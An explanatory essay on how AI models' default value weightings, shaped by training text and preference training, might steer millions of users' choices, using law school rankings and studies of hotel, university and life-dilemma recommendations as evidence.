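# What happens when one AI model's default value weightings shape millions of choices

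## What a default weighting is

A default weighting is the relative importance that a ranking or an AI model gives to each consideration when the person asking has not stated their own. Someone who asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini which of two job offers to take may mention the salaries and commutes without saying how much a shorter commute is worth to them. If the model recommends one anyway, it has supplied an exchange rate between money and time that the user never gave. Human advisers do this too, but a careers counsellor sees a few hundred people while a single model answers millions, so a leaning in its default weighting could affect a great many decisions.

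Publishers of college and law school rankings faced the same problem decades before chatbots existed. Their formulas are public, so they are the easiest place to see what a weighting does.

### Why "best" needs weights

Choosing between two options requires weights only when neither is better on every attribute, which is the case for most real choices. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each option's score on each attribute by that attribute's weight and adds up the results. The weights add up to 1.

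Data alone cannot supply the weights. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, call the choice of variables and weights normative, meaning that it depends on a system of values. They also give the ratio of two weights an exact meaning. It is a rate of substitution, or how much an option must gain on one attribute to make up for losing a point on another. If reputation has a weight of 0.4 and job placement 0.2, a school that loses one point of reputation must gain two points of placement to keep the same overall score.

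Jeffrey Stake, a law professor at Indiana University, concluded in Minding the Campus' *The US News Rankings Are Consistent with Aristocratic Values* that there is no best law school, just as there is no best kind of music, because sensible people weigh the factors differently. Leaving a factor out gives it a weight of zero, so a ranking that ignores tuition, Stake's example, suits applicants who can pay anything. The form of a measure also matters. Stake showed that a school's rank might change substantially if the ranker used faculty per student instead of students per faculty member. The two ratios contain the same information, but inverting a ratio stretches some gaps between schools and shrinks others.

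### Two formulas for the same law schools

The magazine U.S. News & World Report first ranked law schools in 1987, and its list became the one people in the legal profession mean when they mention a school's rank. *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (Frye and Ryan, 2025) describes how the formula changed. Reputation was the largest component for years, but most of the weight is now on whether graduates find jobs and pass the bar exam.

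| Component | Older formula | Newer formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity (test scores, grades, acceptance rate) | 25% | 10% |
| Placement (jobs and bar passage) | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026) listed component weights for the April 2026 edition that match the newer formula. A school now needs to gain about 0.43 points in placement to offset a one-point loss in reputation, down from two points under the older formula.

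Each formula implies a view of what a law school is for. Putting 65% of the score on reputation and selectivity treats a school mainly as a source of standing, while putting 58% on placement treats it mainly as a route into legal work. Frye and Ryan would object that U.S. News never had a theory of legal education and simply wanted to sell magazines. They may well be right about the motive, but the weights favour some schools and applicants whatever the motive. The same holds for an AI model, whose default weighting need not reflect anyone's intention.

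In a January 2023 letter to deans, U.S. News said that after talks with more than 100 deans and law school representatives, it agreed that outcomes deserved more weight because students cared about them. The letter is reproduced in Spivey Consulting's *Official U.S. News Statement on Law School Rankings Methodology Changes* (2023). The magazine was also under pressure from a boycott of its data requests, which more than 60 schools eventually joined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026).

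The choice of weights changes the order of a ranking. TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026) lists each school's reputation rank among academics beside its overall rank. Berkeley ties for 5th on reputation but is 16th overall. Harvard ties for 2nd on reputation and is 6th overall, while Penn ties for 8th on reputation and for 4th overall. An applicant who cared only about academic reputation would therefore order these schools differently than the overall ranking does.

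Values also enter through definitions, where they are harder to spot. Employment counts for 33% of the current score, but somebody has to decide what counts as a good job. Fortune's *Yale, Harvard Law Schools Dump U.S. News School Rankings* (2022) reported a complaint from Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, that the old approach discouraged schools from supporting students who wanted public-service careers. Part of the dispute concerned school-funded fellowships, often in public-interest work, which had earned less credit than other jobs. The 2023 letter promised them full weight. The current wording, quoted by TaxProf Blog (2026), still gives maximum credit to long-term, full-time fellowships if the role requires bar passage or a law degree. A change like this can reorder schools without changing the headline percentages.

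A published weight does not always match a factor's real influence. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who scores professors on publications, teaching and administrative work, with a weight of one third each. Suppose all three scores vary equally, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other but none with publications. Teaching taken alone then accounts for about 66% of the variation in the final score, and publications for about 23%. (The three shares add to more than 100% because teaching and administration overlap.) By this measure, teaching matters nearly three times as much as publications, although the dean gave them equal weights.

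### How an assistant's weighting differs

An assistant's weights are a by-product of training, not entries in a table, and outsiders have to infer them from its choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) did this with hotel rooms. They instructed models to choose on a user's behalf, gave no information about the user, and presented 240 pairs of rooms that differed in price, view, floor and four other features. They then fitted a standard economic model of choice to the answers. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the coefficient on price gives the extra money a language model would spend to get that feature. This is an exchange rate, like the ratio of two weights in a ranking.

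This worked for three large models, though their exchange rates differed considerably. Several smaller models failed. Some chose whichever room came first, and some appeared to prefer higher prices. A model may therefore have no coherent weighting.

When a model has a default weighting, the wording of the question can change it. When Reusens and colleagues cut the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the hotel club, the value of club access fell by about half in all three models. Adding a few lines about boats and sunsets nearly doubled the value of a harbour view for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Some of this is reasonable, since a traveller would also pay more for a club after learning that it serves breakfast. Paraphrasing the question is a cleaner test of stability, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's valuations stayed fairly steady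 under it while Llama 3.3 70B's did not.

A model's default weights may work more like a fixed order of tie-breaks than a weighted sum. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of similar products in a mock online shop, again with no stated preferences. Most relied heavily on customer ratings and, when the ratings were equal, on price. OpenAI's o4-mini was 81 percentage points more likely to pick a product if it had the higher rating. Among 30 people who saw the same pairs, the effect was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

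An assistant also delivers its weightings differently from a ranking. A ranking is a public list, so applicants, deans and journalists can all argue about the same numbers. Gerken could attack the magazine's "one-size-fits-all metrics", as WHDH's *Yale Law School parts ways with U.S. News & World Report rankings* reported, because the metrics were published. An assistant answers one person at a time, so the user cannot tell whether thousands of people with different lives received the same recommendation, and an employer that loses the comparison may never learn that it took place.

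Unlike a printed list, an assistant can adapt to the user. Stake once built an online Law School Ranking Game in which visitors picked the factors and set the weights themselves. An assistant can in principle let users do the same through conversation, which is the best reason to expect less uniformity from assistants than from rankings. So far, the adaptation is crude. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the cheaper room every time, however small the saving. Cherep and colleagues saw much the same in their shop, where a priority mentioned in a profile dominated the choice and largely suppressed the rest.

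An assistant can also decline to choose. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) gave five models twenty decisions that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With nothing in memory about the user's tastes, the models picked an option without laying out the trade-off in only 0 to 3% of answers. A saved note that the user prefers short, simple answers raised the figure to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 33% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but GPT-6 Luna stayed at 3%. The hotel and shopping experiments required a choice, so they measured how a model weighs things when it chooses but did not measure how often it would choose unprompted. This limitation matters more for chatbots, which can answer with a list of pros and cons, than for agents instructed to buy something.

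### How a slight tilt becomes unanimous advice

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Job A scores 9 out of 10 for professional growth and 3 for closeness to family. Job B scores 5 and 8. Let w be the weight on growth, so that closeness to family gets 1 − w. The totals are:

- Job A: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w
- Job B: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

Job A wins when w exceeds 5/9, or 0.556. Suppose many people face this choice and their own weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Left to themselves, 44% choose A and 56% choose B.

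If they all use an assistant with w = 0.6, it favours growth only mildly and scores the two jobs closely, with 6.6 for A and 6.2 for B. But it has to name one, so it recommends A to everyone. If 30% of users follow the advice regardless of their own weights and the other 70% decide as before, A's share is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.444, or 61%. About 17% of all users end up in job A although their own weights favoured B. Among them, a person with w = 0.5 loses half a point, while someone who cares only about family loses five.

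An assistant with w = 0.55 would have recommended B to everyone, and A's share would have dropped to 31%. So a difference of 0.05 in one model's weight moves 30% of the users from one job to the other. The number who move depends on how many people follow the advice, and hardly at all on how far the weight is from the threshold.

A's share would be smaller if the assistant's weight varied with the wording of questions. If the weight varied evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, the assistant would recommend A in 72% of conversations and A's share would be 53%. If the assistant asked each user about family before recommending an offer and used the answer, the share would return to 44%. The harm would also be smaller if the people who follow advice were mostly those without a strong view of their own. Real job seekers rarely hold the same two offers, and people with different options can receive different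 recommendations from identical weights. The example therefore fits a choice among a few famous colleges better than a choice among thousands of local employers.

### What would have to be true

The fear is that assistants' defaults could push a whole population towards one set of priorities and hold it there. This would happen only if four separate things were true, and researchers can test each of them.

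If one assistant leaned towards growth and its rival towards family, their effects would partly cancel. But there is some evidence that assistants lean the same way. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that three models from different developers all favoured growth over connection when forced to choose in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit. Algorithmic monoculture is the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm or very similar ones.

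The example's 30% figure for how many people follow the advice is made up, and the true figure could be far lower. Even the famous law school ranking may have lost much of its influence, since Frye and Ryan found that applicants' preferences the following year barely track changes in a school's rank.

Millions of small nudges could cancel out across users and options, or they could accumulate on the same few. Outcome homogenization is the extent to which the same people or options get the same result from different deciders, beyond what independent decisions would produce. Monoculture, the use of a shared model, makes homogenization more likely but does not guarantee it, because a model that adapts to each user may still give varied answers.

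Entrenchment means a lasting rise in the share of people or institutions that follow one value weighting, which the system then helps to keep in place. A jump from 44% to 61% would qualify if it persisted after the next version of the model removed the original tilt, for example because the people who took job A had come to care more about growth as a result, or because employers had redesigned their jobs to suit the assistant's weights.

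## Where assistants' default weights come from and what they are

Rival assistants could push people in the same direction only if their default weightings had something in common. Some similarity is likely because developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods to adjust them towards answers that raters like. Each developer also decides how its assistant should behave when a user has not stated a preference, and those decisions can correct a shared leaning or add to it.

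### What the training text contributes

Before developers train a language model to give advice, it learns to continue a question the way its training text would, so the options that people write about most come up most easily. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) point out that a model trained on web data meets far more text about American universities than about Brazilian ones. A student who asks it for a good university may hear mostly about American ones, although nobody at the developer chose that.

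The text differs between languages, and the advice can differ too. In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three models, now several generations old, act as advisers on university applications, relocation and travel. They asked each model, in six languages, to analyse three options, such as Harvard, Kyoto and Tsinghua, and score them out of 10. In one case GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University, which is in Beijing, 7 points in English but 10 in Chinese, where it also dismissed the university's disadvantages.

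Liu and colleagues summarised the differences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distribution of scores in one language matches the distribution across all the languages combined, and grows as the two diverge. For university advice it averaged 0.41 for GPT-3.5, 0.38 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.33 for GPT-4. Claude's figure ranged from 0.29 in German to 0.50 in Chinese. A model that marked everything more generously in one language would also get a high figure, so the measure alone does not prove favouritism towards local universities. It does show that one model can give different default advice to speakers of different languages, which counts against the idea that a model applies the same weighting worldwide.

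These were finished assistants, so some of the gap may come from later stages of training. The other measurements below were also made on finished assistants, so they show what an assistant's weights are, but not how much comes from the original text and how much from later training.

### How preference training can turn a majority into near-unanimity

In preference training, raters see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The raters may be people or other AI models. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that scores answers, so that its scores predict the raters' choices. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on their rewards, r(A) and r(B), as follows:

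P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose response A recommends the job with more professional growth, response B recommends the job closer to family, and 60% of raters prefer A. The odds in favor of A are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the formula makes the reward gap r(A) − r(B) equal to ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Next the developer adjusts the assistant to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The number beta (β) sets the size of that penalty. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, and p is the trained model's probability of giving A, training looks for the p that maximises

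p × ln 1.5 − β × [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

The first term is the extra reward from giving A. The term in square brackets measures the distance from the starting model and is zero when p is 0.5. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = (ln 1.5)/β. The trained model therefore gives A with odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β.

| Beta | Odds of answer A | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
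| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |

The model reproduces the raters' split when β is 1, but when β is 0.1 it gives the majority's answer almost every time and rarely gives B, which 40% of raters preferred. This effect is known as preference collapse, and it happens here even though nobody lied, made a mistake or intended to exclude the minority. The model exaggerates narrower majorities less. If 52% of raters prefer A, the trained model gives A about 69% of the time at β = 0.1.

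The starting model also matters, because training multiplies the odds it already gave each answer. If the training text made the model give A only 10% of the time, a 60% majority among raters would raise that to 14% at β = 1 and to 87% at β = 0.1. The weaker the penalty, the more the raters' leanings replace those of the training text.

The 60% figure also doesn't show whether the raters disagree with each other. Every rater might find the two answers almost equally good and pick the growth answer six times out of ten, or 60% of raters might always want growth and 40% always want family. Both groups would produce the same data, and therefore the same reward and the same assistant. But the first group would be content with either answer, while the second needs an assistant that asks which kind of person it is advising.

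Simple comparisons also don't record how strong preferences are. If following answer A leaves 60% of users one point better off and 40% five points worse off, users lose 1.4 points on average, but the majority still marks A as the better answer and training still favours it. Developers could recover some of this information by asking raters how much better one answer is, or by recording who the raters are and what they care about.

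The calculation is idealised because it assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that only two answers exist. A third answer could explain the trade-off and ask about the user's priorities. If raters preferred that answer to A by two to one, and the starting model gave all three equally often, then at β = 0.1 the trained model would give it about 1,000 times as often as A. Preference collapse would then produce an assistant that almost always asks. This may partly explain why the five models in Cahyono's experiment so rarely picked an option without explaining the trade-off. So whether collapse entrenches a value depends on which answers raters were offered and which they rewarded.

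### What OpenAI intends

Developers set some default weights themselves rather than leaving them all to raters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the company trains them to follow it. Much of the document consists of defaults, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the assistant's "best guess" when a user or developer has not specified a preference. Some defaults, such as tone, can change with the context of a conversation, while others, such as objectivity, change only with an explicit instruction.

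These defaults mostly govern when the assistant may take a side, and none of them sets how many dollars of salary a shorter commute is worth. Under the rule "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users towards aims of its own, including through selective emphasis or omission. In a related rule, OpenAI tells the assistant to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly. The stated reason is that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

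OpenAI's examples apply this to personal decisions. When a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the assistant gives the advantages of each in the approved answer and argues for adoption in the rejected one. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the assistant leaves the decision to the user and asks when the feelings began to change in the approved answer, and simply says yes in the rejected one.

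If assistants always behaved like this, default weightings would matter much less. But even a balanced answer has to weight the positions it covers. OpenAI tells its models to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence behind it, so an unusual priority may get a sentence where a common one gets a paragraph. Some requests also can't be answered in a balanced way, since an agent booking a hotel has to book a particular room, and a list of three universities leaves out all the others. In these cases the Spec advises the model to consider how far an action depends on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate.

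The Spec also deals with influence at scale. One of its highest-level principles commits OpenAI not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or to undermine human autonomy. This principle is aimed at deliberate misuse. It does not obviously cover a slight preference for growth over family that training produced by accident and that the model repeats across millions of conversations.

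A published intention is also weaker evidence than a measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully match the Spec. Training can lag behind the document, teach behaviour that conflicts with it, or miss situations that arise only in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The Spec omits the exact training recipe, so outsiders cannot look up beta and work out how strongly training amplified any majority.

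OpenAI also argues that smarter models will not make these choices unnecessary, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. That seems right. A more capable assistant may predict a commute more accurately, but no correct value exists for an hour with one's children. OpenAI last announced changes to the Spec on August 18, 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), they mainly concerned teenagers, false premises in questions and clarity about what models can do. The neutrality rules are not on the list.

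### Growth and connection in everyday dilemmas

The clearest evidence of a shared leaning comes from the Reddit study by Chen and colleagues, which used dilemmas from four advice forums. More than half came from a forum for advice from women and almost a third from one about careers. The rest came from forums about friendship and for advice from men. In one dilemma, a user is torn between moving to a city and staying in a small town.

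GPT-4o first read each dilemma, along with the costs and benefits of both options, and named the main value behind each option. In the example of the move, it named fulfilment for the city and stability for the small town. Two researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92%. The team then grouped 2,288 distinct values into four broad ones: growth, security, achievement and connection. Finally, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each read the dilemmas and the two options, and had to choose one option without explanation.

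The researchers scored the results with a winning rate. For two values i and j, it is

R(i, j) = times the model chose i over j / dilemmas in which i and j conflict

A value's overall winning rate is the average of its rates against the other three, and 0.5 is neutral. If growth won 70% of its conflicts with connection, 60% with security and 50% with achievement, its overall rate would be 0.6. The three rates count equally, even if one kind of conflict is much rarer than another.

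Chen and colleagues used a bootstrap to test whether the differences could be due to chance. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the data, recalculated the winning rates each time, and checked how often the gap between two values changed sign. Connection came last in all three models, with p-values below 0.001. Growth beat security in all three as well, though the evidence was weaker for GPT-4o (p = 0.018). Growth and achievement were too close to separate in any of the models, so the analysis does not show that growth alone ranks first.

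The pattern mostly held within each forum. Growth significantly beat connection in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and forum. The exception was DeepSeek on the men's forum, which supplied the fewest dilemmas. The weighting also varied with the subject. All three models chose security more often, and growth less often, on the women's forum than on the career forum.

Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of choices unchanged. The rest, roughly one in 13, depended on which option came first, but they are too few to explain why connection ranked last.

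A bigger problem is that the study has no human comparison, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work. People often write to a friendship forum because a friendship is going badly. The option labelled as connection may mean forgiving someone who keeps letting them down, and a sensible human adviser might also reject it. If so, the models' low score for connection reflects the dilemmas people post more than any leaning of the models' own. The labels are also rough, since one option can serve several values. Moving to a new city to live with a partner, for example, serves both growth and connection. The study is good evidence that three assistants answer alike, but weaker evidence that they undervalue relationships.

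### What hotel features are worth in a model's choices

The hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues does have a human reference, and it measures weights in money. It uses a choice model, which treats each room as having a total value, or utility:

U(room) = position constant + sum of (coefficient × feature) + random error

The position constant captures any advantage a room gets from being listed first or second. The chance of choosing room A is e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B)), where U leaves out the random error. This formula has the same form as the one for raters in preference training. The researchers adjusted the coefficients until the formula fitted a model's 240 choices as closely as possible.

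For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the coefficient was 3.09 for a harbour view and −13.25 for price. Both are in standardised units, so converting them to money requires the standard deviation of each variable. Prices ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, with a standard deviation of about HK$566. Half the rooms had the view, so its standard deviation was 0.5. Ignoring the minus sign, the value of the view is (3.09/13.25) × (566/0.5), or about HK$264 a night.

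The human figures below come from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues, who asked people about the same features at a hotel in Hong Kong.

| Extra paid per night (HK$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
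| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

People valued the view most, while all three models put club access first and free cancellation second. The models differed on amounts, with Llama willing to pay more than twice as much for club access as Gemini would. The earlier test with shorter descriptions showed that part of the club's high value came from its longer description.

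Gemini, the newest of the three, came closest to the human figure on every feature except the view. Reusens and colleagues stress that the human figures give a sense of scale and are not correct answers. For example, a model that valued a view at HK$771 would still be wrong for a guest who doesn't care about the view.

Some of the estimates are also unstable. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two rooms, GPT-4o's value for the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, and Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193. Gemini's barely changed. Converting the position constants into money puts the value of being listed first, in the first run, at about HK$103 for Gemini and about HK$957 for Llama, which was more than Llama's value for the view, the minibar or several floors of height.

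Information about the user changed the weights far more. When the prompt included three past choices in which the user took the more expensive room, the value placed on club access rose more than sixfold in Llama, more than eightfold in GPT-4o and about tenfold in Gemini. Examples did not always work as intended. A single clear example of a user choosing the cheaper room raised the value GPT-4o placed on every feature except the minibar.

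Descriptions of the user had even larger effects. Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Gemini's value for club access jumped from HK$849 to HK$92,562. In the human study, business travellers valued it at HK$513 and leisure travellers at HK$411. Much of Gemini's jump is explained by arithmetic, because price should hardly count when someone else is paying, and dividing by a price coefficient near zero gives an enormous number. The effect of adding the three expensive past choices to this description is harder to defend, because Gemini then favoured higher prices as such.

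Describing the user as a student on a budget pushed the models the other way. GPT-4o and Llama took the cheaper room in more than 95% of cases, and Gemini took it every time. One sentence of background can therefore override a default weighting, which limits how far defaults alone could standardise people's choices. But the assistant may then rely on a stereotype instead. If every student gets the cheapest room and every business traveller the most comfortable one, choices vary more between groups but little within them.

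### Which universities the models suggest

University advice is closer to the choices that college rankings influence, and here a model has to come up with the options as well as weigh them. Shailya and colleagues tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They wrote 360 user profiles that combined 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. For each profile, they asked the models for three universities with master's programmes where the student would have a good chance of acceptance. They repeated this basic question ten times per profile on each model, making 10,800 queries, and also tried versions with extra information.

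Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations, depending on the model, went to institutions in the United States and the United Kingdom. The two countries have about 19% of the 1,503 universities in the QS ranking, which the study used as its catalogue. That comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because American and British universities are concentrated near the top of the ranking and many students who want to study abroad hope to go there. A better baseline would be where similar students apply, but the study has no such data.

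*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) cites a study that comes closer to a human baseline. In that study, by Gupta and Ranjan (2024), about 72% of models' suggestions were top-ranked institutions, which account for under 9% of real enrolment. Enrolment is limited by the number of places, so it understates how many people would like to attend. The gap still matters, because applicants who all followed such advice would compete for a small share of the places.

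The models in the university study also named very different numbers of universities. Llama named 481 in 58 countries, while Gemma named universities in only about a sixth of the world's countries. Of the roughly 46 Indian universities in the catalogue, Llama named one, and Gemma and Mistral named none. When a model never names a university, it in effect gives zero weight to everything about it, however good its teaching or low its fees. The hotel experiment could not detect this kind of omission, because the researchers supplied both rooms.

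Economic class also changed the suggestions. Shailya and colleagues scored each university's reputation from 0 to 1 according to its QS rank, with unranked universities at 0. Mistral's suggestions averaged 0.96 for wealthy profiles and 0.57 for poor ones. On this scale, that is like dropping from about 44th place to below 500th. Llama's average fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.79.

The researchers call this digital gatekeeping, because many leading universities offer scholarships. A defender of the models could reply that a student who mentions having little money is asking for affordable options. Cost is a fair reason to suggest a different university, but the question was about the chance of acceptance, and a student's income is a poor guide to that. A better answer would have included well-known universities with generous aid and explained that aid.

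Prompting the models for universities accessible from the student's region helped only a little. Llama's average accessibility score, which is based on distance, rose from 0.31 to 0.40, while its average reputation score fell from 0.85 to 0.54. India and Brazil still scored zero for coverage in all three models. An instruction can change how a model weighs the options it considers, but it works poorly if the model cannot recall good local ones.

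These models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than those behind the leading assistants, and the researchers warn that their findings may not extend to larger systems. Larger models should at least be able to name more universities, and an assistant with web search can find others, so assistants probably now suggest a wider range. The weight on prestige may be more persistent, because limited knowledge of universities is not its only cause.

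Some evidence for this comes from a task that did not require the models to recall anything. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache had four models score candidates for scholarships, jobs, loans and other benefits out of 10. The candidates had identical credentials except for their university. Those from MIT scored on average 0.30 points higher than those from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. To separate the effect of prestige from that of country, the researchers added a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one. They found that prestige added about 0.19 points and being in a developed country added about 0.13.

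These effects are small, and scoring an applicant is a different task from advising one. But a small effect can decide a close comparison, as with the two job offers.

### From forced choices to ordinary advice

The Reddit and hotel studies did not also present the same choices to the models as open questions, so they do not show how much of a forced-choice leaning remains in ordinary conversation. The leaning could disappear, or it could remain in subtler forms, such as which consideration the assistant mentions first or how much space it gives to each.

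Two of the studies suggest that letting models answer more freely does not remove the leaning. Models could name any institution in the world in response to the university question, but their answers still concentrated on two countries. Liu and colleagues asked for written analysis along with the scores and still found differences between languages. When they instructed models to reason step by step before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, the differences sometimes widened, especially in languages other than English.

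In these studies, models from different developers usually leaned the same way but by different amounts. Connection ranked last in all three models that faced the Reddit dilemmas, and club access ranked first in all three that chose hotel rooms. But the value placed on club access varied by a factor of two, and the share of American and British universities varied by 28 percentage points. These differences matter less when one option is much stronger overall, because even assistants with very different weights will all recommend it.

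Newer models may differ from those tested here. The most recent one with a measured set of exchange rates is Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026. Its weights were the closest to the human figures overall, which is reassuring for the average guest. But they were also the most stable when the researchers reworded the question or reordered the rooms, so Gemini would more often have put identical guests in the same room, while Llama's erratic answers would have spread them across different ones.

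## Whether people adopt the weights in AI advice

Chen and colleagues measured a leaning towards growth over connection in three models. This leaning affects users only if they consult an assistant, its answer shifts their priorities or their choice, and they act on the result. A lasting change also requires them to keep the new priorities, but a temporary shift can still affect a single decision. For example, a student whose priorities shift for an hour can submit a different college application in that time.

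### How many people ask

EAB's *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026) reports that 46% of US high school students had used AI tools to research colleges, up from 26% in spring 2025. EAB, an education consulting company, surveyed 5,095 students in October and November 2025. Of those who had used AI in their search, 62% used it to find schools that would suit them and 48% used it to discover schools they might not know about.

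Default weightings matter most for questions about fit, but they matter less when students state their own priorities. One student in the survey asked for recommendations based on what the assistant already knew about them, which left most of the weighing to the assistant. Another wanted to stay in state, spend little and put studies first, and did not care about campus life. That student supplied most of the weights, so there was little left for the assistant's defaults to determine.

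EAB also found that 18% of students had dropped a college from their list because of what AI showed them, while 34% had become more interested in one. The report prints these figures beside others that cover only students who use AI in their search. If the 18% has the same base, it amounts to about 8% of all students. Dropping a college also doesn't prove that a student adopted the assistant's weights. A student who crosses off a college after learning that they can't afford the tuition is applying their own weights to a new fact.

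Few students treat chatbots as a leading source. Only 7% named AI tools among their two most trusted sources of accurate information, up from 3% in the spring, and 7% said AI was one of their first points of contact when looking into a particular school. Few parents rate AI highly either. *AI Gains Ground as a College-Search Tool for Parents* (Walsh, 2026) reports on an EAB survey of more than 2,500 parents in April and May 2026. About a third of those helping with the search used AI, but only about 11% of parents rated AI tools among the most helpful sources, compared with 53% for colleges' in-person events.

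These are self-reports, and 72% of the students were female and 63% were in their final year. EAB also sells enrolment services to colleges, including help with appearing in AI answers, so it benefits if colleges believe AI is influential. In Prothero (2026), *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?*, however, its vice president warned against giving AI advice more weight than advice from families, teachers or counsellors. She also said that many students have no counsellor with time for them. For those students, the alternative to an assistant's default weighting may be very little advice.

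Half of Americans now consult AI about money, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*. Assistants can bring up considerations that users did not. In research that Stanford Graduate School of Business described, AI responses mentioned liquidity (how easily savings convert to cash) 83% of the time, although only 6% of users had raised it.

### A shift in priorities that soon faded

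The fact that people ask AI for advice does not show that the answers change their priorities. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) directly tested whether they do, using assistants that made no recommendations.

Their preregistered experiment took 200 US adults through three rounds. In each round, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice to the person facing it, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay in a preferred city with a partner. The first and third rounds involved no AI. In the second, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers prompted the assistant to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend an action or promote a value. The other 50 read a fixed text of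 about 350 words, compiled by the researchers from the same three models' answers, that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of reading AI-written text.

The questionnaire describes people with various values, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how much each person resembles them. Rahman and colleagues grouped the answers into openness to change, self-enhancement (which covers achievement and power), conservation (which covers security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others). They subtracted each participant's average rating, because someone who rates everything highly has not revealed any priorities. They then calculated

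personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement)/7 − (conservation + self-transcendence)/2

A score of zero means equal weight on personal and social values. The effect of a conversation is the change in a group's score from the first round minus the control group's change.

Personal focus rose by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) more among participants who talked to ChatGPT than in the control group. The difference was 0.38 points (0.46) for Claude and 0.31 (0.37) for Gemini. Shifts of this size move an average participant to between the 64th and 70th percentile of the original group. Most of the increase came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, and participants' raw ratings for concern for others hardly changed.

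The shift was in the same direction as the leaning in the models' own choices, but the experiment does not show that the leaning caused it. Participants reused words and ideas from their conversation in the advice they wrote, but those who reused more did not shift more. How much they liked the assistant did not predict the shift either. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so extra time thinking about the dilemma may explain part of the result.

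By the end of the third round, the difference from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. About a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose personal focus kept rising slightly, so the participants who had talked to an assistant also ended slightly above where they started. The session took about half an hour, so most of the effect disappeared within minutes.

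### Moving together without becoming alike

Rahman and colleagues found a common shift in which values people put first, but detected no convergence. Suppose three people put weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on growth. If a conversation adds 0.1 to each weight, the average rises but the three people disagree as much as before. If it instead moves the weights to 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, they converge and the average stays the same.

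The researchers measured convergence as the distance between each participant's values and the average of the rest of their group. Immediately after the conversations, this distance had not reliably shrunk. By the third round it had shrunk relative to the control group, clearly for ChatGPT and Gemini and less certainly for Claude. Participants became more alike in how sharply they ranked some values above others, but not in which values they favoured.

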